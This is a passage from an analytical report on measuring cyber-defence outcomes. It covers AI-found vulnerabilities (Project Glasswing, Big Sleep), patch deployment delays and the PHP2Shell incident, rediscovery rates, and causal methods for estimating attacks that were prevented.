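If the analysts find three attacks, the best estimate is 3 ÷ 0.05 = 60 hidden attacks, or a miss rate of 10%. Because three is a small number, the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 24%. After a year of similar months, they would have found about 36, which narrows the range to between 7% and 13%. That assumes neither the system nor the attackers changed much during the year.

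A centre can reduce the work of the check by sampling more heavily where mistakes are likely and weighting the results to compensate. Across the five methods that Tsegai and colleagues tested, 18% of the alerts that were closed after searches returned nothing were real attacks, roughly twice the share among other closed alerts.

The people doing the check shouldn't see the AI system's verdict, since Bono's analysts missed far more when they saw it. They will miss some attacks anyway, especially if nearly everything they read is harmless. Mixing in some alerts from known attacks would show how many they miss and keep them attentive.

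Banstola and colleagues recommend a similar check as a next step, in which independent analysts would redo some of the cases. Their own study did not include one, and they warn that analysts who had read the assistant's draft were not independent judges of its accuracy.

Even a well-run check covers only attacks that raised an alert. Centres also write exclusions into their detection rules to suppress known false alerts, and *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) finds that these exclusions accumulate and persist. Herley described the reverse problem, in which no observation can justify removing a countermeasure. When an exclusion hides an attack, no alert shows that the exclusion should be removed, so a centre would have to sample the excluded events as well.

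## Records of deployed systems: from a written fix to an installed one

Even a correct patch protects only the machines that run it. The deployment gap is the time between someone writing a fix and the affected machines running it. Benchmarks stop once the fix is written, so evidence about this gap has to come from records of real systems, such as vendors' timelines, breach reports and internet scans.

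Suppose a researcher finds and reports the overflow in the warehouse server's log-in code. Somebody writes a fix, and the maintainers accept it and release a new version. Each operator then has to test that version, install it and restart the server. The restart is easy to forget. An update replaces the program's files on disk, but a running server keeps using the old code in memory, so the 17-character name still triggers the overflow until somebody restarts the server.

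### Found, reported and fixed

AI has sped up the finding of flaws far more than the rest of this sequence. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to find flaws in important software before attackers could use AI to do the same. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws that its models have found in open-source projects. On 2 November it stood as follows:

| Stage | Findings |
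|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed in a released version | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without the outside review, so some may be false alarms. It had reported only 1,862 of the flaws that went through review, and it blames limited capacity for the backlog.

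About 12% of the reported flaws had a released fix. The share is low partly because many of the reports were recent. But the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, says that by 22 May Anthropic had already reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had fixed 97. Even if all 629 fixes in the November count were for those early reports, only 39% of them would have had a released fix after more than five months.

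Anthropic's May 2026 update, *Project Glasswing*, acknowledges that progress was once limited by how quickly people could find flaws, but is now limited by how quickly they can verify, disclose and patch them. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down its reports. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes the same problem elsewhere, with programmes that pay for bug reports closing because of the backlog.

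Outsiders have questioned the figures. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it strange that almost none of the flaws had a patch, and criticised the company for withholding details. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the public ledger about five months after the launch. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes, but the ledger listed only 202 findings as fixed. Among the flaws whose severity both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings. In 18 cases, someone had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it.

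Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, and one of his comparisons is too harsh. He divides the 202 fixes by all 26,153 candidates at the time and gets 0.8%, but most of those candidates had never been reported to a maintainer, and false alarms don't need fixing. Dividing by the number of reported flaws would be fairer. The severity gap is more worrying, because maintainers with little time rely on severity ratings to decide what to fix first.

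Earlier announcements from Google and OpenAI each covered only part of the sequence. In August 2025, Google announced the first 20 flaws found by its AI system Big Sleep. That October, Google DeepMind reported that its patching agent CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, and OpenAI said that ten of the flaws found by its agent Aardvark had public identifiers. A count of accepted fixes is closer to a measure of defensive success than a count of flaws, but readers can't work out how often maintainers accepted CodeMender's patches without knowing how many it submitted.

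### From a released fix to a running one

The best-known figures on installation come from Verizon's annual report on data breaches. They cover the flaws on a list kept by the American cybersecurity agency CISA, which includes only flaws that attackers are known to have used. Part of the data comes from the security company Qualys. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes more than a billion anonymised records from four years of reports, which show how many cases of each flaw remained open over the weeks.

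According to the Center for Internet Security, the average time to fully resolve a flaw rose from 32 days to 43 in Verizon's latest report, while the median organisation had roughly 50% more critical flaws to resolve. The 43 days include testing, installation and delay. The figure probably understates how long the average organisation takes to fix a flaw, because companies that track their flaws with a commercial tool are likely to patch sooner than those that don't, and because flaws on CISA's list should get priority over others.

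Attackers seem to be benefiting. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that exploiting a flaw overtook stolen credentials as the most common way into a network, for the first time in the 19 years of Verizon's report. IT Brew's *By the numbers* says 31% of breaches began this way. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* says Verizon's researchers blame slow patching more than AI-assisted attacks. The breaches date from November 2024 to October 2025, before Project Glasswing and most of the models in this year's tests, so they can't show what those models have changed.

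Scans measure installation more directly. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* follows a pair of flaws in PHP. Its scanners contact servers across the internet, record the PHP version each one reports, and count a server as patched on the day they first see it running a fixed version. Since the running program reports the version, this method can detect when an operator installed the update but forgot to restart the program. It can't cover machines inside a company's own network, and some servers don't reveal their version. It may also count a server as exposed when the operator has fixed an old version by hand without changing its version number.

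### Counting exposed machines

We can compare delays at different stages by measuring exposure, which is the number of unpatched machines added up for each day from when an exploit first exists. One machine unpatched for ten days adds ten machine-days, as do ten machines unpatched for one day.

Suppose 10,000 machines run the warehouse server. The maintainers release a fix on day 0, and operators patch half of the remaining machines every 30 days. An exploit appears on day 5. With N machines, a half-life of h days and an exploit on day a, the exposure is:

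E = N × (h / ln 2) × 2^(−a/h)

The middle term is the average time a machine waits for the patch, here about 43 days. The last term is the share of machines still unpatched when the exploit appears, here 89%. Multiplying the terms gives about 386,000 machine-days.

| Change | Exposure in machine-days | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 386,000 | |
| Fix released a day sooner | 377,000 | 9,000 fewer |
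| Half-life cut to 15 days | 172,000 | 214,000 fewer |
| Exploit on day 0 | 433,000 | 47,000 more |

A model that writes the patch a day faster saves 9,000 machine-days, while getting operators to install it twice as fast saves over 20 times as much. Patching benchmarks score the writing, which is the smaller part of the delay here. But they mostly score whether the patch works, which still matters a great deal because installing a fix faster saves nothing if it leaves the flaw open.

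The 43-day average happens to match Verizon's figure, but Verizon measured something slightly different: the time an organisation takes to finish patching, not the time for a single machine. Real patching also doesn't follow such a smooth curve, and a quick start by most operators can't make up for a few who never patch. If nobody ever patches 500 of the 10,000 machines, the exposure in the first year after the exploit rises to about 549,000 machine-days.

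### A released fix helps attackers too

An earlier release saves 9,000 machine-days if the exploit still appears on the same date. But the exploit may appear sooner, because a fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of the warehouse server, see that the new one checks the length of a name, and work out that a long name will break the old one. If attackers always need five days to do this, releasing the fix a day sooner also brings the exploit forward by a day, and the exposure after the exploit stays at 386,000 machine-days.

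Five days may be generous. In April 2026, cPanel fixed a serious flaw in its software for managing web servers and published the new versions about 28 hours after confirming the problem. MacDonald reports in *Reverse-Engineering CVE-2026-41940 (SessionScribe)* that a working proof of concept was public by the end of the same day. cPanel's full email to its customers went out the following afternoon. The company made the fix quickly, but some customers probably had too little time to read about it.

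Automatic updates can close most of this gap. In July 2026, WordPress, a widely used program for building websites, forced an update onto affected sites to repair a critical flaw (Wordfence, *wp2shell Aftermath*, 2026). With a half-life of one day, the 10,000 machines in the example would have an exposure of about 450 machine-days, or 14,000 if the exploit appeared immediately. Without automatic updates, protection can be uneven. Wordfence gave its paying customers a firewall rule against the attack on the day of the patch, but its free users had to wait 30 days.

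### Why operators wait

Operators have a good reason to distrust updates that install themselves. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Falcon, its program for detecting attacks. The file made Falcon try to read a 21st value from a list of 20, which crashed both Falcon and Windows. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers failed, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers could no longer start properly, and staff had to repair them by hand.

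Some customers had set Falcon to stay a version or two behind so that others would run into any problems first. The setting covered new versions of the software but not this kind of file, so their computers crashed too.

An operator who remembers that day may want to test the next update, and the exposure formula gives a rough estimate of how much exposure testing adds. If the owners of the 10,000 machines try the fix on 100 of them for a day before the rest begin, exposure rises by about 9,000 machine-days. Waiting a week adds about 67,000. The one-day trial looks worthwhile, since it would have revealed CrowdStrike's fault, which crashed machines almost immediately. Neither trial would catch a fault that appears only at the end of the month, when the warehouse sends its invoices. How long to test depends on how much harm a crash would do and how likely an attack is, and sensible operators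 can disagree.

### PHP2Shell, October 2026

Two PHP flaws that Censys tracks, together known as PHP2Shell, led to the most public test of the deployment gap this year. They could let a stranger run code on a server without logging in, and PHP runs on about 70% of the websites whose server language is known. Deniz (2026) explains how the flaws work in *php2shell*. In one, a request that uses up its memory allowance at the wrong moment leaves half-prepared data behind, which PHP later uses. In the other, a fatal error leaves PHP pointing at memory from an earlier request, and the next request uses that memory even though PHP has released it.

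Researchers found several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but the maintainers left them alone because nobody seemed able to exploit them. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, reports that the security company Calif built working exploits this year with help from AI and told the PHP Foundation, which looks after the language. The foundation spent months arranging for the largest web hosts to get the fixes before a public release planned for 21 October.

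Poireault (2026), in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*, reports that a user of the Hacker News forum posted the flaws' identifiers and the range of affected versions the day before the patches were due. PHP's security team confirmed that it would release them at 2 p.m. GMT on 21 October, or sooner if details got out or attacks began. The EU's emergency response team advised organisations that couldn't patch at once to consider disconnecting affected websites from the internet.

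Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to exploit the flaws to 17 October, three days before the leak. Whittaker thinks skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. On the evening of the leak, about 16 hours before the patches, a suspicious request reached a decoy server run by the company OffSeq. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) notes that its decoys couldn't have been exploited, so they recorded attempts and tools rather than break-ins.

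Many organisations followed the advice to disconnect. Finland shut its public government web services, and the Dutch cybersecurity agency took down its own site, according to BriefTea's *Websites worldwide go offline after two serious flaws found in PHP*. McElroy (2026), in *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings*, reports that the BBC and local councils also acted to protect their services. The Wikimedia Foundation switched off several systems until it could patch them, and some people temporarily lost access to parts of Wikipedia. The foundation finished its emergency work at 12:30 a.m. UTC on 22 October (EconoTimes, *Wikipedia Outage Reports Top 3,000 During Wikimedia Security Work*, 2026), about ten and a half hours after the scheduled release.

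Taking a site offline protects it from attack over the internet but also shuts out every visitor. That counts as a failure on the patching benchmarks, though it may well have been the right choice for a government website on the afternoon of 21 October.

Installing the fix took more than downloading it. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the right package and how to tell whether the update had taken effect. Deniz, by contrast, updated more than 300 websites in 24 hours and credits an existing list of which server ran which version. The account promotes the tool that kept the list, but the explanation is plausible because operators need to know a server exists before they can patch it.

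The PHP project released fixed versions of its four newest branches. Three older branches got only source code changes, which operators had to apply themselves, and anything older got nothing. PHP also runs in office routers, storage devices and other equipment. Sanabria, writing in late October, considered these devices a low risk as long as they weren't reachable from untrusted networks, and gave priority to public websites.

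The attacks that followed were milder than many had feared. According to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, nobody had publicly reported a successful attack on a real organisation by 26 October. The security company Palo Alto Networks had linked a break-in at a European government agency to PHP2Shell, then withdrew the claim because it couldn't confirm how the attackers got in. A research group in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses, 171 of which were sending actual code. Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity had watched attackers gain control of a decoy server 35 times, though he had set it up to make the attack easy.

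Better exploits existed. Trail of Bits said it had built one that worked against ordinary server settings, and kept it private. Deniz mentions a researcher who took about 19 hours to get into an unpatched server holding $2,000 in Bitcoin as bait, and someone got past the firewall rules that the web company Cloudflare had challenged the public to beat. So the flaws were exploitable, but most attackers hadn't yet managed to use them at scale. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, has a headline about the exploit ravaging servers, which is hard to reconcile with the other reports.

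By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. Whittaker credits both luck, because the flaws were difficult to exploit, and the early fixes for large hosts. Those fixes could have greatly reduced exposure. If hosting companies ran half of the 10,000 machines in the earlier example and patched them before the public release, exposure would fall by 193,000 machine-days, nearly as much as from halving the half-life. It is harder to determine whether any of these measures prevented attacks.

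Whittaker warned at the end of October that much of the internet was still vulnerable. Two days before the patches, Poireault's magazine had reported the rating agency Moody's finding that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch. At that pace, many PHP servers would stay vulnerable until late January 2027. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* that researchers had also found another flaw, which would not get an emergency patch.

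### Whether deployment should count against a model

*One does not simply defend agentically*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in September 2026, starts from a maxim of the security researcher Halvar Flake: "All offensive problems are technical problems, and all defensive problems are political problems". "Political" here covers what most people would call organisational. An attacker has to work out whether an exploit exists and how to avoid detection. A defender who wants to update a warehouse server has to find out who is responsible for it, agree on a time to take it offline, and persuade a manager that the risk of an attack outweighs the risk of a fault. The agency argues that defenders therefore can't use AI the way attackers can, although it thinks they can do a lot to benefit from it.

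PHP2Shell fits the maxim fairly well. The technical difficulty of the exploit held most attackers back, whereas operators had a working fix and struggled to find the servers that needed it. But "all" is too strong. The AI agent that guarded the wrong function in mruby failed at a technical problem that better management could not have solved. WordPress's forced update also shows that a technical mechanism can settle an organisational question in advance, provided people trust it.

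*AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, predicts that the contest between attackers and defenders will shift to tasks that have not yet been automated. If that is right, installing fixes will matter more as models get better at finding and repairing flaws.

A model's developer could still object that the model isn't responsible for whether anyone installs its patches. Suppose a model writes two equally good patches, one for a browser that updates itself overnight and one for a router that nobody has touched in years. The browser patch protects millions of people while the router patch protects almost no one, even though both show the same skill. Assessors don't lower a model's attack score when no criminal uses its exploit, so it would be inconsistent to lower its patching score when no operator installs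 its fix.

This objection seems right for a test of what a model can do, because a score that mixed the quality of a patch with the habits of the people who install it would be a poor measure of either. The objection is weaker when someone uses the score to argue that a model makes the world safer, because that claim depends on patches running on real machines. Anthropic treats the number of released fixes as a more reliable sign of impact than the number of confirmed flaws, but notes that a released fix may not be widely installed.

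A model can also reduce some of the delay. A short patch with a clear explanation and a good test takes less time to review, and an accurate severity rating helps the maintainer pick the right patch to review first. Assessors could also test the later stages by giving a model a simulated company with 50 forgotten servers, some running old versions of PHP, and measuring how many it finds, updates and restarts within a day without interrupting the company's work.

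## Estimating attacks that did not happen

A patch can be correct and installed on every machine without preventing any harm, if nobody was going to attack. To know what a defence achieved, an assessor has to compare what happened with what would have happened without it.

Statisticians call these two possibilities potential outcomes. Let Y(1) be the harm a company suffers in a year with a defence, and Y(0) the harm it would suffer in the same year without it. Then:

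benefit = Y(0) − Y(1)

A company can observe its harm with the defence, Y(1), or its harm without it, Y(0), but never both. The statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference in 1986. For a company that has the defence, Y(0) is the counterfactual harm.

If a break-in at the warehouse server costs its owner $200,000, the year after a patch could go several ways:

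| What attackers do, and what the patch does | Loss without the patch | Loss with the patch | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody attacks | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| An attacker tries the long name, fails and gives up | $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 |
| An attacker fails with the long name and gets in with a stolen password | $200,000 | $200,000 | $0 |
| Nobody attacks, and the patch locks out customers for a day | $0 | $20,000 | −$20,000 |

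An owner who patches the server and then loses nothing can't tell whether the patch saved $200,000 or made no difference.

Scoring an attack also requires a counterfactual, but one that is easy to establish. Servers don't normally make strangers administrators, so when a 17-character name has that effect in a test, the attack must be the cause. An assessor can confirm this by resetting the server and checking that nothing happens without the attack. A defence can be tested in a similar way in a laboratory, where the assessor can send the same attack to a patched copy and an unpatched copy. But an assessor can't rerun a year at a real company with the same attackers to see what would have happened without the defence.

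### Would an attacker have found the flaw?

Much of AI's help to defenders so far has been in finding flaws for maintainers to fix. A fix prevents harm only if an attacker would otherwise have found and used the flaw before somebody else fixed it. Researchers have therefore tried to measure the rate of rediscovery, which is how often a second party independently finds the same flaw.

The RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) examined more than 200 exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. Outsiders found and disclosed 0.87% of the flaws in the group's stock in a typical 90-day period, 5.76% in a typical year, and 40% over the full 14 years.

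Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, got a higher figure from public records. Of 2,679 mostly serious flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL, 340 (12.7%) had reports from at least two different parties. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android. Their first version, which *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017) summarises, gave an overall rate of 15% to 20%. They lowered that estimate after learning that some duplicates in Chrome's records came from Google's own automatic fuzzing or from one person reporting twice.

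The two studies differ mainly in whose discoveries they compare. RAND compared a private stock of flaws with what the public found, and people who build exploits may look in different places from people who report flaws. Herr and colleagues compared reporters with one another, many of whom were searching the same browser for the same rewards. Their count of duplicates misses anyone who would have found a flaw after the fix came out, since nobody reports a flaw that is already fixed. It also includes some duplicates that aren't independent, because reporters read each other's work.

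A defender needs to know how often an attacker would find a flaw that the defender has found. This rate can differ greatly from the share of attackers' flaws that defenders find. Suppose attackers hold 200 flaws in some software, defenders fix 10,000, and 12 are on both lists. The defenders have removed 6% of the attackers' flaws, but only 0.12% of the fixes removed a flaw that the attackers held. Applying the 6% to the 10,000 fixes would credit the defenders with 600 useful fixes instead of 12.

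### More people running the same models

Two people who give the same model the same code will tend to find the same flaws, so AI should make rediscovery more common. Maintainers say they are seeing this. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), a discussion on an open-source security mailing list, Greg KH wrote that different groups were reporting the same Linux kernel flaw within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Bagnall estimated that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, are reported more than once. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg links the duplicate reports at curl, a data-transfer program, to several people running the same tools.

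Another contributor to the mailing list was sceptical because they had reported about a dozen flaws to one large project without hearing of a duplicate. If a third of that project's flaws had duplicates, 12 in a row without one would happen less than 1% of the time. But the project may not have checked all the reports yet, and the figure of a third is one developer's impression of a different program.

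Experiments also suggest that rediscovery can be easy. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) gave ten cheaper models the code in which their company's AI system had found 95 flaws. A finding counted only if it identified the same piece of code, the same cause and the same effect. In four attempts, the best model found 65 of the flaws (68%), and all ten models together found 85.

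*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) reports much lower discovery rates on six flaws linked to Anthropic's Mythos. GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. With so few flaws, GPT-5.5's true rate could be from 4% to 78%. The programming language may explain some of the gap, because the Mythos test used low-level C code. In the study by Simecek and colleagues, the typical model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript programs but only 31% of those in C.

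In both experiments, the researchers told the models which files to examine. An attacker searching a whole project would not have that help, but could use a stronger model and search for longer.

Valsorda (2026), who used to lead security for the programming language Go, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that attackers can now get the same findings from their own models, though they probably have the same trouble separating real flaws from false alarms. The evidence makes a rise in rediscovery likely, but all the real-world duplicates come from people who report what they find, which attackers don't do.

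A high rediscovery rate also reduces the credit due to any one finder. If three groups report a flaw in the same week, the maintainers would have heard about it a few days later without the first group. The first group's model prevented only the attacks that would have happened in those few days.

### From fixed flaws to prevented attacks

Let n be the number of flaws that defenders fix. Let r be the chance that an attacker would have found a given flaw before anyone else fixed it, and u the chance that the attacker would then have used it. The expected number of flaws kept out of attackers' hands and out of use is:

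prevented = n × r × u

With 1,000 fixed flaws and a 2% chance of use, a rediscovery rate of 5% gives:

1,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 1

At a rate of 50%, the patches would prevent ten attacks. Even if a model wrote 1,000 perfect patches and all of them were installed, it could have prevented one attack or ten, depending on this rate, which no patching test measures.

The 2% is also a guess. Joos (2026) reports a count by Garrity of 1,061 flaws that people found with AI's help in the first half of 2026. Attackers are known to have used 14 of them, or 1.3%, which is about the rate for flaws in general. This is close to 2%, but it covers public flaws that attackers could read about, whereas u concerns attackers who find a flaw by themselves. An attacker who went looking for a flaw may be much more likely to use it. The count of 14 also leaves out attacks that nobody noticed and attacks still to come.

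Suppose defenders publish 1,000 fixes and attackers use the same 1.3% of the flaws, or 13, against unpatched machines. If attackers would have found and used only one of those flaws on their own, the fixes may have led to more attacks than they prevented. In 2005 Eric Rescorla questioned in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* whether searching for flaws was worthwhile, and doubted its long-term value. Andy Ozment replied with evidence that just under 8% of the flaws in Microsoft's security bulletins had more than one discoverer.

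Comparing 13 with one understates the value of the fixes. An attack that uses an unknown flaw can reach every machine, while an attack after the fix reaches only machines without the fix. Attackers may also have already known about some of the 13. About 23% of the flaws exploited in the first half of 2026 were in use on or before the day they became public.

Fixing a flaw also does less good if the attacker has another. Ablon and Bogart point out that a low rediscovery rate could mean that flaws are hard to find, or that software contains so many that two people seldom find the same one. If flaws are that common, an attacker who loses one can soon find another, and the formula overstates what the fix prevented.

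### Randomised trials

Nobody can observe Y(0), the outcome a protected company would have had without the defence, but researchers can estimate its average across a group. If they assign the defence at random, the protected and unprotected groups would have fared about equally without it, so the unprotected group's average outcome is an estimate of the protected group's average Y(0).

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) followed 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system, who each received a simulated phishing email with a link about once a month for eight months. Employees who clicked saw a page of training if they were in one of four trained groups, or only an error message if they were in the control group. On average, about 14% of the control group and 12% of the trained groups clicked, a difference of 1.7 percentage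 points.

The control group mattered because click rates varied so much between emails. About 31% of recipients clicked on an email about holiday policy, but fewer than 2% clicked on one about an Outlook password. A hospital that trained everyone, and happened to send the holiday email first and the password email last, could have concluded that training had nearly eliminated clicks.

The main weakness is that clicks on fake emails don't measure harm. If an attacker sent a similar email to 10,000 employees, training would cut clicks from about 1,400 to 1,200, which might not prevent a single break-in. Also, nobody redesigned the emails to get past what the training taught, as a real attacker might.

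A trial could count break-ins instead, but it would have to be very large. Suppose 2% of companies have a serious break-in each year and a defence halves that. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, researchers would need to follow about 2,300 companies with the defence and 2,300 without it for a year. If the defence prevented only one break-in in ten, they would need about 73,000 in each group. Few companies would let chance decide whether they get a promising defence, but more might agree to join a waiting list in random order. The companies still waiting would serve as the control group.

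### Insurance claims and careful companies

Insurers know which customers had costly incidents, and they ask about customers' defences before selling a policy. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared its clients' answers to security questionnaires with their claims. Companies that automatically applied secure settings to their computers were about one-sixth as likely to have had an incident as companies that didn't.

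Companies choose their own defences, however, and careful ones differ in many other ways. Imagine that, without automatic settings, 2% of careful companies and 6% of careless ones would have an incident each year. The careful companies adopt the settings, which halve their risk to 1%. A comparison then shows 6% against 1%, a sixfold difference, although the settings only halved the risk. In percentage points:

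observed gap (5) = benefit of the defence (1) + gap that existed anyway (4)

Ho and colleagues mention a study that may have this problem. Kweon and colleagues found that, among 7,089 South Korean organisations, those that spent more time on security training had fewer incidents. The training could have prevented incidents, or the difference could be due to other practices, if organisations that train their staff more also patch promptly and hire better people. The weak result from the hospital trial makes the second explanation more plausible, though the two studies measured different outcomes.

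Unreported breaches can hide a defense's benefit. Suppose a monitoring system lowers the breach rate from 4% to 2%, but also raises the share of breaches that companies notice from 45% to 90%. The recorded breach rate would be 1.8% with or without the system, so the system would seem useless. Insurance claims also leave out losses too small for the insurer to pay.

Claims are still better evidence of losses than surveys, because insurers check them before paying. In the 2017 IEEE interview *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness*, Herley doubts that survey totals for cybercrime are even within a factor of 100 of the truth. If 1,000 respondents represent 200 million adults, one person who wrongly reports losing $50,000 adds $10 billion to the total.

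### Attackers who go elsewhere

The benefit of a defence depends on whether we measure it for one account, one company or everybody. Multifactor authentication requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Microsoft researchers estimated in 2023 that it cut the risk of account takeover by about 99%. In Marsh McLennan's data, companies that used it widely were only 1.4 times less likely to have an incident. The two studies differ in several ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that an attacker who fails to get into one account can try another, or exploit a flaw in a server.

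Attackers can also move to other victims, which criminologists call displacement. Between 2004 and 2006, British banks replaced signatures on card payments with a chip and a PIN. By the industry's count, fraud with lost and stolen cards fell from about £115 million in 2004 to £54 million in 2008. Over the same period, fraud by phone, post and internet, which requires only the card's details, rose from £151 million to £328 million. Some of that rise would have happened anyway because online shopping was growing quickly, and nobody can say exactly how much of the fraud moved.

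Even a perfect randomised trial can give misleading results if a defence displaces attacks to other targets. Suppose ten attackers will each break into one of 100 companies. Fifty companies, picked at random, get a defence that always works, so all ten attackers go to the other 50. The break-in rate is 0% with the defence and 20% without it, but there are still ten break-ins, as many as if no company had the defence. Researchers can avoid this error by assigning the defence to whole regions or industries, provided attackers don't move between them.

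### Natural experiments and decoys

In a natural experiment, a law or an event gives some people a defence and not others, for reasons unrelated to how careful they are. For example, American states passed laws at different times requiring companies to tell customers about stolen data. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti compared identity theft across states from 2002 to 2009 and estimated in 2011 that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

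That estimate rests on victims' reports to the government. A letter about a breach may prompt someone to report a theft they otherwise wouldn't have, which would make the laws look less effective than they were. If states passed their laws in response to a sudden rise in identity theft, a return to normal could make the laws look more effective than they were.

Decoy machines record attacks whether or not a victim notices. In 2019 Ben Collier and colleagues used decoy records to study booters, which flood a website with traffic for a fee. Many booters bounce the traffic off other people's servers, and the decoys posed as such servers. After the FBI shut down several booters in December 2018, the number of attacks fell by a third for at least ten weeks. But the decoys recorded only attacks bounced off servers, so if customers switched to another method, their attacks would be missing from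 the data.

A decoy can also stand in for the unpatched server that an owner no longer has. Someone could put 100 unpatched copies of the warehouse server online, filled with invented orders. If attackers broke into six of them in a month, they might also have broken into about 6% of real servers without the patch. The estimate would apply to attackers who scan the whole internet and try every address. It would be a poor guide to those who choose a company for what it owns, since they have no reason to attack a decoy.

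### Google, Big Sleep and the SQLite flaw

Defenders occasionally claim to have stopped a particular attack. In *A summer of security*, Walker (2025), a Google president, announced that the company's AI agent Big Sleep had discovered a critical flaw in SQLite, a database program included in many other programs. Walker said that only attackers had known of the flaw and that they were about to use it. Google believed this was the first time an AI agent had helped to "directly foil efforts to exploit a vulnerability in the wild".

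A Google spokesperson gave more detail in The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*. The company's analysts had found signs that attackers were preparing to use an unknown flaw, but couldn't identify it. They passed their limited clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to find the flaw.

The flaw is well established, and SQLite's developers fixed it in late June 2025. MITRE's official record, *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), credits the discovery to Vlad Stolyarov, a Google analyst, "with assistance from" Big Sleep. It rates the flaw 7.2 out of 10, which is high but not critical. The Hacker News quotes the developers' explanation that an attacker would first need a way to send arbitrary commands to the database. Attackers would therefore usually have needed a second weakness.

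Anyone outside Google has to infer the rest. The flaw that Big Sleep found may not be the one the attackers had, because several flaws could fit limited clues. The attack may not have been imminent, and the attackers may have switched to something else when the fix came out. SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* reports that Google refused to share technical details, and that it was unclear what information Big Sleep had been given or how the company had judged the risk.

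Later evidence hasn't settled the matter. In April 2026 CISA still listed the flaw as having a proof of concept, the category below confirmed attacks. We would expect that listing whether Google had foiled an attack or none had been coming. SQLite is built into other products that each need their own update, so attackers with a working exploit would probably have had targets well after June 2025. Either the attackers gave up, or nobody noticed their attacks, or they never had an exploit for this flaw.

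Google could strengthen its claim by giving outside analysts part of the attackers' code to check whether it triggers this flaw and fails on the fixed version. Records of the same attackers trying and failing against updated machines would be even stronger evidence. Google may have good reasons for secrecy, such as protecting how it monitors attackers. Even without such proof, this case is better evidence of prevented harm than an ordinary fixed flaw. If the clues pointed to this flaw, an attacker had already found it, so r is 1 and u is probably far above 2%.

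### What a quiet year is worth

Most defenders have no such clues and know only that they saw no attack after a fix. The fix may have stopped one, but attackers may also have never looked, chosen another company, broken in unnoticed, or kept an exploit for later. The exploits that Ablon and Bogart studied lasted 6.9 years on average before they became public, so a year without a known attack is normal even for a flaw that somebody can exploit.

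If a patched server goes a year without a break-in, that is only weak evidence that the patch works. Suppose attackers break into 10% of unpatched warehouse servers each year. A patched server is certain to get through the year without a break-in if the patch works perfectly, but it still has a 90% chance if the patch is useless. One year without a break-in therefore raises the odds that the patch works by a factor of only 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1. Raising the odds tenfold would require 22 patched servers to all go a year without a break-in, or about 230 if attackers break into only 1% of unpatched servers each year.

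Those numbers hold only if owners notice every break-in. If they notice half, it takes 45 servers instead of 22. The 10% rate also has to be known, and it has to come from servers without the patch. This limit is weaker than Herley's, which is that no quiet period can prove a system secure. Many quiet years can add up to good evidence, but only when compared with years on unprotected machines.

Counting blocked attempts doesn't avoid the problem. A firewall in front of the warehouse server might block a million log-ins with long names in a month, and its maker could advertise a million prevented attacks. If the server already has the patch, all of those log-ins would have failed anyway.

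## What published model assessments count as defensive success

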